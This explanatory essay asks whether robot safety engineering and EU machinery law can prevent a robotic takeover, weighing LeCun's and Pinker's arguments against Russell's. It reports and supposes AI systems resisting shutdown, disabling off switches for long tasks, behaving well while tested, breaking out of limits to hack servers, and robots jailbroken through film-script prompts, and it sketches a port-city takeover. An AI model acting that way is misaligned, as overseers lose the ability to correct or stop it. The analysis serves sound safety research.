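# Can safety engineering in robot design reliably prevent a robotic takeover?

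## What would a robotic takeover be, and what does safety engineering cover?

A robotic takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines gain lasting control over what humans can decide, partly by physical means, and humans cannot reverse it. The idea and the word "robot" both date to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers revolt. Engineers are now interested in it because learned software has begun to direct machines that move among people. Some engineers think only very bad design could lead to a takeover. Whether they are right depends on what would count as a takeover and what safety engineers set out to do.

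A robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically with some independence, such as a factory arm, humanoid, drone or driverless car. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), similarly defines a robot in its vocabulary standard ISO 8373 as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", where autonomy means performing intended tasks based on sensing, without human intervention. Under the same standard, an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". Many humanoids in 2026 are borderline cases because a human operator still does part of their work.

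The controller is the software that determines what a robot does. ISO uses "robot controller" more broadly to mean the hardware and software together, but a plan to take over could form only in the software. The software can run inside the robot or on a distant server, where it can direct thousands of robots. Engineers call robots that share the same software, maker or control service a fleet.

AI researchers usually write about loss of control, which is broader than a robotic takeover. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses the term for situations in which humans can no longer reliably adjust AI systems by oversight, correction or shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *Reframing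 AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fake evidence overwhelms the courts. In a robotic takeover, machines must end up with the control that humans have lost. This need not happen suddenly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, open takeover with a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends at a trigger point.

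### The conditions for a takeover

*SysAdmin* states that loss of control requires a system with strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third requirement, that humans deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to cause harm. A takeover through robots requires more, because robots have safeguards and people can fight back. Five conditions must hold at once, and a robot's designer influences each to a different degree.

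A robotic takeover would require a controller able to plan it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that such a system would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would achieve. The software in a robot vacuum cleaner has none of these abilities. Carlsmith allows the "system" to consist of many smaller ones, so the planning could happen in a data centre while simple machines carry out orders. A designer can limit a robot's controller to one task, but not if customers want a machine that follows open-ended instructions. The designer also has no control over planning systems that run elsewhere.

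The controller also needs a reason to act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do under ideal conditions from what it tends to do in real use, and a takeover requires both the ability and the tendency. The reason could be an aim the system acquired in training or an order from a person. Carlsmith describes power as useful to many kinds of agents with many kinds of objectives, so a system might seek it to achieve an ordinary goal, without being hostile. AI agents without bodies have already broken out of their assigned limits. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents found an unplanned way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into another company's servers. A robot maker that buys its model from an AI company also gets the model's tendencies, though the robot maker can test for them and train against some of them.

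For a takeover, the controller must be able to reach enough machines or infrastructure. Designers decide whether a robot accepts remote commands, who can change its software and whether it works without a network. Buyers and governments decide how many robots there are and where they work, for example in toy shops or power stations.

The safeguards must then fail together, because one stuck brake on one robot does not threaten human control. The danger is common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several safeguards or robots at once, such as an update that switches off the stopping function across a fleet. Robot designers have more influence over this condition than over any other. For example, they can put the stopping function on separate hardware that controller updates cannot reach.

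Finally, a takeover requires that humans be unable to recover. People can cut the electricity, block the roads and wait for batteries to run down. These remedies fail if the machines also control the power supply and repair shops, or if people depend on the machines' work for food. Designers can help by fitting manual controls and physical disconnects, but only operators and governments can keep trained staff and spare capacity.

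Since all five conditions must hold, breaking any one of them prevents a takeover. But the conditions are not independent, because a controller that can plan and has a reason to act would work to bring about the other three. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance and the five were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each of the other three instead had an even chance once the first two held, the result would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 800. These figures are invented and show only how much assuming independence can understate the risk. Nobody can yet supply real ones, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no consensus on how to account for dangerous capabilities that compound one another.

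### Safety, security and alignment

Safety engineering means finding the ways a machine can do harm and designing the machine to remove them or make them rare. For a factory arm, an engineer might list crushing, trapping and dropped loads, then lower the arm's speed, put up a fence and add safety functions. A safety function is a part of the machine whose only job is to prevent harm, such as one that stops the arm when a person comes near. An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine at once.

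Much of safety engineering involves choosing a safe state, in which the machine can do no harm, and designing the machine so that faults lead to that state. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. In a lift, for example, cable tension holds the brakes off, so the brakes grip the rails if the cable breaks. For many machines, the safe state is standing still without power, but a flying drone or a walking humanoid falls if it loses power.

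These methods deal mainly with accidents. Two other kinds of problem can cause the same injury or blocked doorway, and people often confuse them with safety issues in the narrow sense.

| Field | Source of the harm | Example: a robot that carries boxes in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A fault, a mistake or an unforeseen situation | Dust covers a sensor, and the robot drives into a worker |
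| Security | An opponent | An intruder sends false commands, and the robot drives into a worker |
| Alignment | The system's own aims | A controller that training rewarded for deliveries blocks the way to the stop button, because stops cost deliveries |

The difference matters because dust blocks sensors by chance, while an intruder may wait until the second sensor is out for repair. A capable controller with the wrong aims may do the same, and it has the further advantage of already being inside the machine. An engineer can therefore learn little about either case from showing that two sensors rarely fail together by chance.

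*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a security failure in which no part broke. Barez and colleagues attacked several AI-controlled robots using only text prompts. The robots refused plainly malicious commands but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. The harmful aim came from the people giving the orders, so this was not a failure of alignment in the sense used above, though training the model to refuse reliably would have helped.

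Research effort is uneven across these fields. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer address cybersecurity or standards. Safety engineering can extend beyond these topics, and safety engineers have begun to work on loss of control over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies STPA, a method that treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, including its people, as well as failures of parts.

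### What "reliably prevent" can mean

A promise that good design will reliably prevent disaster may refer to any of these claims:

- *No robot injures anyone.* This is the traditional concern of machine safety, usually in the weaker form that injuries are rare.
- *No robot exceeds its permitted actions.* Each machine stays in its zone, keeps to its speed limit and obeys only authorised people.
- *No group of machines gains lasting control.* This is the claim that rules out a takeover.

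Safety engineering can prevent injuries without preventing a takeover. Suppose one company's robots unload the ships, stock the warehouses and service the electricity substations in a port city. Every robot has a safety function that never fails to stop it when a person comes within two metres. One night the robots' controller sends them to stand in the doorways of the substations and warehouses, and it changes the list of people who may order goods. When workers walk up to the doors, the robots stop, as designed, and block the way. Nobody is injured, but the controller now decides who gets food and power.

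The city could end this within hours with forklifts and a few electricians. It becomes a takeover only if people no longer have the vehicles, keys or skills to clear the doors and run the substations themselves before supplies run out. In the more familiar reverse case, a factory arm can injure a worker without making a takeover more likely.

Limiting each robot to a list of permitted actions is not enough to prevent a takeover either. In the port city, the list may allow each robot to park in a doorway and move goods. It covers one robot at a time, whereas many robots would control a city together. Even for one robot, the list is hard to write. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

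The word "reliably" also means something different for preventing injuries than for preventing a takeover. Engineers accept a low rate of injuries and learn from each one. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so they would have no chance to correct the design afterward.

### Robots in late 2026

Humanoids get most of the attention but are a small share of the world's robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation's figures for service robots, which LiveNews.co.nz published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), show sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mainly for the home, and almost 250,000 professional ones. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, taller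 than 140 cm, were sold that year.

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). On 4 December the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), reported the firm's latest count of over 16,000 more in the third quarter, which brought the year's total to over 38,000. The third quarter alone roughly matched the figure for all of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. All such counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also cites one research firm's figure of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's figure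 of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

Most of these machines do not yet do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehouses and logistics 5%. The robotics federation adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely. In 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The best robot of 2025 had taken more than two and a half hours. But as Barez points out, the 2026 robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

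The way engineers control robots has also changed. For decades, they programmed a caged robot to repeat a fixed task, so anyone could predict where its arm would go. Barez describes the robots now entering homes and hospitals as running on foundation models, large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data, like those behind chatbots. When told to clean up a spill, such a robot interprets the room, infers what the person wants and plans its actions on the spot.

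Many robot makers use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into movements. Counterpoint Research reports that makers are now combining these with world models, which predict how a scene will change, so that one system can generate actions and anticipate their results over a long task. This is a kind of planning, but predicting that a box will slip falls far short of the strategic awareness in Carlsmith's list.

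Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and AgiBot had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If a company's models share software, one flaw could affect thousands of robots at once. For now, these robots mostly dance, greet visitors and collect data, and they could not keep a power grid running. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will exceed 510,000 by 2030.

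## Why do some engineers think good design is enough, and what is the reply?

In 2016 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who then led AI research at Facebook, wrote in a post that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design". He compared such a robot to a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post, which LeCun tagged as not really serious. Muehlhauser took the tag to cover only the post's other idea, a specialised AI built to destroy any malevolent one.

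Three other scientists have made related arguments: Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; and Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol. None of the four defends every step, but their texts together give an argument with five premises:

1. A takeover would require several gross design mistakes in the same machine.
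2. Intelligence does not bring a desire for power, so a machine would seek power only if someone built that desire in.
3. Engineers can build guardrails into a machine that it cannot break.
4. Capable machines will arrive gradually, so engineers will find and fix faults while the faults are small.
5. Makers, buyers and governments want safe machines and will insist on them.

The premises about motives and guardrails explain why the mistakes would have to be gross, and those about gradual arrival and incentives explain why somebody would catch them.

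### The case in detail

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and treats the goal as separate. Humans combine cleverness with a drive to dominate because natural selection is competitive, but a designed machine need not have that drive. LeCun, interviewed in TIME (*Yann LeCun*, 2023), gives the example of orangutans, which are smart but have no desire to dominate anybody.

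Pinker also considers takeover stories self-refuting. In his view, they feature people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) similarly denies that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people.

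LeCun has also proposed a way to build safe machines, called objective-driven AI. Unlike a plain language model, which produces its answer word by word, LeCun's machine would search for the best plan. A world model would predict the result of each possible plan, a cost module would score that result, and the machine would carry out the plan with the lowest cost. According to the LeCun paper quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, engineers could hard-wire basic drives into the cost module. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists LeCun's proposed guardrails, which include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

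If s(a) is the predicted result of plan a, the machine picks the plan with the lowest cost C(s(a)) among those whose predicted results satisfy every guardrail. The machine therefore cannot choose a plan that it predicts will break a guardrail, which is what LeCun means by safety "by construction". LeCun told TIME that designing the guardrails is somewhat like designing laws for people. Brooks calls mathematical proof for large AI systems a "vain hope", but thinks people can do without it, as they did for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own.

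LeCun explains how AI will become safe by comparing it to the jet engine. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and airliners took decades of careful engineering to become very safe. Nobody in 1960 would have flown a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. LeCun thinks it is just as unrealistic to imagine engineers switching on an untested superintelligence.

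Brooks expects the world to adapt as machines improve. He expects merely grumpy and annoying machines to come first, then more belligerent ones, and only later any that want to destroy people. Hardware also changes slowly. He had seen factory PCs running software from 1990, and one major maker of factory controllers aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

On incentives, Pinker points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. In his opening statement to a British Academy debate, published on Robohub as *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield calls for "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering", arguing that people will not trust unsafe robots. He also wants driverless cars to have their own regulator and accident investigators, as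 aircraft do, rather than leaving safety to the makers.

The four disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks wrote that AI capable of malevolence was most likely centuries away. LeCun expects much faster progress. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun says that machines will without question match humans in all domains one day, but that "we will still be their boss". LeCun reasons that people use these tools to help themselves, so they will keep directing them. This explains why people would want to stay in charge, but LeCun relies on the guardrails to explain how they would do it.

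### Can a machine seek power without wanting it?

Muehlhauser replied to LeCun that the worry is that a machine could do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that if a system can influence many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

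For example, suppose a warehouse robot earns one point per delivery. Each trip is 100 metres long and passes ten people, and every metre of clearance the robot gives a person adds two metres to the trip. At two metres per second, a robot that keeps one metre away from people travels 120 metres in 60 seconds and makes 60 trips an hour. A robot that keeps no distance travels 100 metres in 50 seconds and makes 72. The robot that brushes past everyone therefore gets the best score. This happens because the objective rewards deliveries but not clearance, even though nobody designed the robot to dislike people.

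An engineer who notices this can require half a metre of clearance. The robot will then keep exactly half a metre away and look for gains by neglecting something else the objective omits, such as keeping fire doors clear. Safety engineers already list such hazards, and the list for a warehouse robot may be short enough to finish, but for a system that can affect a whole city, it would have to cover everything the residents value. LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness because they protect only things that someone has thought to write down and that the world model can predict correctly.

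Some omissions from a machine's objective matter whatever the goal is. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), argues that a machine has a reason to avoid destruction even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve its objective if it no longer exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general pattern, in which very different goals give a capable system reasons to seek the same things, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

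This reason is stronger for longer tasks. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone switches a robot off for good. The robot could prevent this by disabling the switch, but doing so has a 5% chance of ruining its task. If the task takes a day, the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 95% of the time if it disables it, so leaving it alone is better. If the task takes a year, the chance that nobody switches the robot off is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, so disabling the switch is better. The result is the same whether the task is cleaning floors or guarding a bank. It holds only if the robot understands its situation, can reach the switch and has an objective that gives no weight to obeying people. In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

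The same calculation supports one of the defenders' answers, that nobody needs to build machines with open-ended goals. A robot that fetches one cup of coffee has little to gain from taking control of its surroundings. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer is "Don't build one". Short tasks weaken a robot's reason to resist, and a designer can choose them. But a customer who wants a robot to run a warehouse for years is asking for an open-ended task. Pinker's advice also protects people only if every maker follows it.

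Russell agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. Making a driverless car a better driver, for example, will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. But this separation also undermines Pinker's claim that a brilliant machine would not cause havoc through a misunderstanding, because a machine could understand what people want and still not pursue it. Russell gives Brooks the same answer. The machine may know that its plan causes problems for people, but its objective gives those problems no weight.

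Russell agrees with LeCun that a takeover would result from bad design. He calls the usual way of building AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective, "simply bad engineering". The two disagree about whether competent engineers already avoid this mistake. Missing brakes on a car are obvious, but a missing term in an objective may go unnoticed until a capable machine exploits it. One such oversight can also cause several failures. If a team assumes that the controller will never work against its safeguards, the off switch, the guardrails and the tests may all depend on that assumption.

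### Will people get to learn from small failures?

In a note added to LeCun's comparison with jets, TIME's editors wrote that the trial and error that made aviation safe killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change the next aircraft, but an irreversible takeover would leave no chance to do the same. A capable robot controller might also behave better during tests because engineers are watching, which a jet engine does not do.

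LeCun told TIME that engineers have not begun to solve the safety problem for superintelligent AI because nobody has a good design for one yet. The comparison therefore supports the claim that decades of work can make a dangerous machine safe. It does not show that the first machines will be safe, or that people will wait for the work to finish.

Defenders answer that the early failures will be small. In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Pinker predicts plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This would protect people if small failures came before large ones, people noticed them, and engineers fixed the causes as well as the symptoms. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 fits the prediction, since it was serious but people discovered it and kept control. But a controller able to plan a takeover could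 foresee that a failed attempt would lead people to correct it. It would then have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so people might not get the last warning they would expect from Brooks's series of increasingly unpleasant machines.

Hardware spreads slowly, which gives people time, and humanoids are still rare. Brooks contrasts slow-changing hardware with web software, which companies can update almost hourly. But a connected robot combines the two, so a company might take ten years to install a fleet and then replace its controller in one night.

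Software has also advanced faster than some defenders expected. In 2014 Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give a robot such as the Roomba the kind of broad knowledge that IBM's question-answering system Watson had, because the technical difficulties were enormous. Robot makers now routinely use foundation models to give robots such knowledge. Pinker's 2019 description of AI as limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning is also out of date. Progress may still be gradual, but these forecasts are a poor guide to how long each stage will last.

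Pinker argues more convincingly that, without human cooperation, an AI trying to take control would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and robots. Today's robots could not replace those people. But companies are building more capable robots for ordinary commercial reasons, and Pinker's argument weakens with each job in a chip factory or power station that a robot can do alone.

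### Do makers have enough reason to be careful?

Pinker says accidental deaths fell because governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs, but there are no such statistics on takeovers. Russell adds that the same culture of safety produced the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. When that culture works, it is because people point out how things could fail, and Russell faults Pinker for objecting when people do this for AI.

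The history of nuclear power also supports Winfield's point that unsafe technology loses public trust. Russell reports that from 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. But the public was reacting to accidents it could see. Customers who will reject a robot that hits people have no such reason to reject one that works perfectly for years but has a flaw that would matter only in a takeover.

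Competition makes this worse, because a maker pays the full cost of an extra safeguard while everyone shares the benefit. In an invented example, two makers would each earn $5 million if both spent another year on testing. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and earns $8 million, while the other earns $1 million. If both skip them, accidents put buyers off and each earns $3 million. Each maker earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if both had tested. A maker that values its reputation may choose differently. A rule that binds both makers solves the problem, so Winfield's call for regulation supports the case for good design better than the appeal to customers does.

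### Can partial safety make the eventual failure worse?

Most people on both sides assume that some safety is better than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, challenge this assumption. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. The argument about AI has the same form:

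1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The authors define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, so anyone who rejects it must say which premise is false. The paper exempts ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

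A simple model shows how much the expected damage depends on whether failure is certain. In this model, the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years AI has been growing in power, and failures occur at random at a constant average rate. If the average wait for the first failure is m years, the expected damage is 2m². The last column gives the expected damage if the danger ends after ten years, for example because people stop building more powerful systems and make the existing ones safe.

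| Average wait for the first failure | Expected damage if power grows forever | Expected damage if the danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 7 |
| 10 years | 200 | 16 |
| 100 years | 20,000 | 3 |

If power grows forever, every improvement in safety increases the expected damage, as the authors argue. If the danger ends after ten years, a modest improvement still increases it, but a large one reduces it, because there is a 90% chance that no failure occurs before the danger ends. The numbers are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends on how good the safety measures are and whether power ever stops growing.

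Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become good enough. Every measure relies on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI helped to improve safety as fast as it increased the danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect forever, but they do not show that a failure is certain within a limited period. People could also decide to stop making AI more powerful.

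The argument also counts only the first failure. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so makes the first disaster larger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is plainly right. The authors reply that the later disasters may not be certain, and that the first might prompt people to prevent the next. That is fair, but it means withholding safety helps only if an early failure teaches people something or makes them stop, and otherwise adds a disaster with no benefit.

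A narrower version of the argument does apply to robots. Better collision avoidance is like the chalk: it makes robots acceptable in more hospitals and power stations without making a takeover through them harder. A manual disconnect at each power station is like a net, because it limits the damage even when the robots are capable and numerous. The authors accept that some measures do both, such as handles on the cliff that make climbing easier and also slow a fall. A robot maker that fixes only the faults customers notice may therefore increase people's dependence on robots without reducing the risk of a takeover.

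### Which premises are empirical?

Whether a takeover would require gross mistakes depends partly on what counts as a gross mistake. If an incomplete objective counts, LeCun may well be right, but then skilled engineers can make gross mistakes without noticing. The claim about guardrails is partly mathematical, since a planner that works correctly will reject every plan it predicts will break a rule. Whether its predictions are accurate and its rules complete are empirical questions that nobody has yet answered for a machine with human-level abilities.

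The other three premises are mainly empirical. Researchers can study which aims controllers acquire in training, although a controller that recognises a test may hide them. They can also check incident records to see whether small failures come first and whether engineers fix their causes, but a clean record cannot rule out a capable controller that is waiting to act. The claim about incentives is the easiest to check, because if it is true, makers will delay a profitable robot over a danger that no customer has noticed.

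## What do robot safety standards and machinery law guarantee?

Europe already has some of the regulation that Winfield wants. From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells machines in the EU, including industrial robots, must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies. A correction changed the new regulation's start date from the 14 January given in the first published text.

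The regulation contains broad requirements, for example that a fault in a control system must not put people in danger. Standards bodies such as ISO work out the technical details. Makers don't have to follow a standard, but if the EU has recognised it as "harmonised", authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most makers assess their own machines, declare that the machines comply and attach the CE mark. National authorities can order a recall of a dangerous machine even if its maker met every requirement.

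### How engineers reduce risk

Annex III of the regulation sets out a method that every maker must follow. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, uses the same method. Suppose a company is designing a robot arm that lifts boxes from a conveyor onto a shelf:

1. *Set the limits of the machine.* The engineers write down what the arm will lift, where it will stand, who will work near it and how those people might misuse it, for instance by reaching in to free a jammed box.
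2. *List the hazards.* The arm could crush a hand against the shelf, drop a box or restart while someone is cleaning it.
3. *Estimate each risk.* The engineers combine the severity of the possible injury with its probability. A crushed hand is a severe injury, and it is fairly likely if workers clear jams every day.
4. *Decide which risks are too high.*
5. *Reduce those risks, then repeat the process.* A change can create new hazards. A fence, for example, can trap a worker inside with the arm.

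The regulation also fixes the order in which engineers must try to reduce a risk. They start with the design, for example by moving the shelf so that no gap can catch a hand, or by choosing motors too weak to crush one. If a risk remains, they add protection, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. They may rely on warnings, training and protective clothing only for the risk that is still left. This order makes sense because a weak motor stays weak even when the software goes wrong, while a sensor can break and a worker can ignore a sign.

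ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, applies this method in detail. ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that robots working without a fence must keep within limits on force and pressure, which depend partly on whether the robot clamps a body part or pushes it aside. A robot that has to move at reduced speed can go no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The revision also creates a class of robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard, and sets easier requirements for their controls.

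Under the regulation, an emergency stop must back up other safeguards and must not replace them, so a manufacturer cannot justify a dangerous design on the grounds that someone could press the button.

### How often may a safety function fail?

Sensors, switches and circuits wear out, so standards grade each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it can no longer protect anyone. Machine builders use two scales, performance levels (a to e) and safety integrity levels (1 to 3 for machines). The last column of the table gives the default levels in ISO 10218, according to IBF Solutions. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

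| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Default for industrial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Emergency stop |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Stop triggered by a protective device; reduced speed |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |

At level d, a safety function fails dangerously once in 1 million to 10 million hours of operation. For a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year, that is once in 250 to 2,500 years. But a million such robots would run 4 billion hours a year, so their owners should expect 400 to 4,000 dangerous failures annually. A million is a realistic number, since the world's factories already contain about five million robots.

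Few of these failures injure anyone, because a person must also get in the robot's way before the fault is found. Suppose each robot tests its stopping function at the start of every eight-hour shift, so that a fault lasts four hours on average. If a person steps into the robot's path once in 100 hours, there is about a 4% chance that someone does so during a fault. If one collision in ten causes an injury, the 400 to 4,000 failures lead to about 2 to 16 injuries a year across the fleet. The test interval, the rate at which people step into the robot's path and the share of collisions that injure someone are invented, but the example shows why engineers can accept a failure rate that sounds alarming for a fleet.

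On the same numbers, random faults could hardly contribute to a takeover. Even at the upper limit for level d, only about four of the million robots would lack a working stopping function at any moment. If the faults were independent, the chance that ten particular robots in one port all lacked one at the same time would be about 10⁻⁵⁴.

This calculation assumes that parts fail by chance, but a software error is present from the start in every robot that runs the same software. Standards therefore deal with software mainly through rules on how programmers write and check it, and these rules do not produce a failure rate. A controller that deliberately disables the stopping function across a fleet is not a chance failure either, so a rating of level d does not measure how likely this is.

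### Would a takeover appear in the risk assessment?

The European Union's regulation defines a hazard as a "potential source of injury or damage to health", and a risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of an injury. Engineers who apply these definitions will list crushed hands and falling boxes. They have no reason to list a machine that gains control over what people can decide, because losing the ability to decide is not an injury. They could assess every robot in the imagined port city perfectly and still miss this danger. The regulation also protects property where appropriate, but a robot can block a doorway without damaging any property.

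The definition of misuse has a similar gap. Makers must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A standard example is a worker who reaches around a guard to save time. If a controller bypasses its own safeguards, the definition does not cover it, however predictable it was, because no human did it.

Some of the regulation's other provisions can be read more broadly. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a controller with the wrong aims arguably contains such an error. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This covers hackers but probably not the robot's own controller, which is part of the product. A separate rule requires makers to protect safety-critical software against "accidental or intentional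 corruption", whoever causes it. A maker that took this wording seriously would prevent the controller from changing the safety software.

The rules focus on single machines, but they count machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole as one machine, and the maker must assess the risks of their interactions. The stop controls must also be able to halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A fleet of robots under a single control service might qualify, although the drafters probably had production lines in mind. But even if authorities accepted all of these readings, engineers would still be looking only for ways people could get hurt.

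A takeover seems to belong on the list of hazards because it would injure people, through hunger or violence, but engineers would have to estimate its probability without any accident records. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the same difficulty when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks. It must consider how many people a machine could harm and whether the harm is reversible, and both factors would count heavily in a takeover. But the evidence listed in the regulation is past injuries, known defects, accidents and serious "close calls". The Commission must also consider other relevant information, so it could use laboratory experiments on how controllers behave.

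The method itself could address a takeover if engineers used a wider definition of harm, as the STPA study of loss of control does. No current rule requires the port city's engineers to list one controller's ability to direct every robot as a hazard. If they did, they would follow the usual order and first try to remove the hazard by dividing the robots among separate control systems. They would turn to software that detects suspicious orders only if they could not divide the robots, and would rely least on warnings to the operators.

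### What must makers do about machines that learn?

The regulation contains special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to its preamble, EU lawmakers had in mind machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. But they did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a neural network that was trained at the factory and no longer changes.

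Under one of these rules, the maker must involve an independent inspection body if a safety function depends on machine learning of this kind, such as a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stop the robot. The rule applies only to the part that performs the safety function, so a large neural network that decides where the robot goes and what it picks up needs no such inspection, provided that conventional parts keep people safe.

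A separate circuit that stops the arm whenever a person comes close is a sensible way to prevent injuries, because engineers can trust the arm around people without understanding the neural network that moves it. The circuit offers much less protection against a takeover, which the network could pursue through movements that the circuit allows. Inspectors would have examined the circuit but not the software that planned the takeover.

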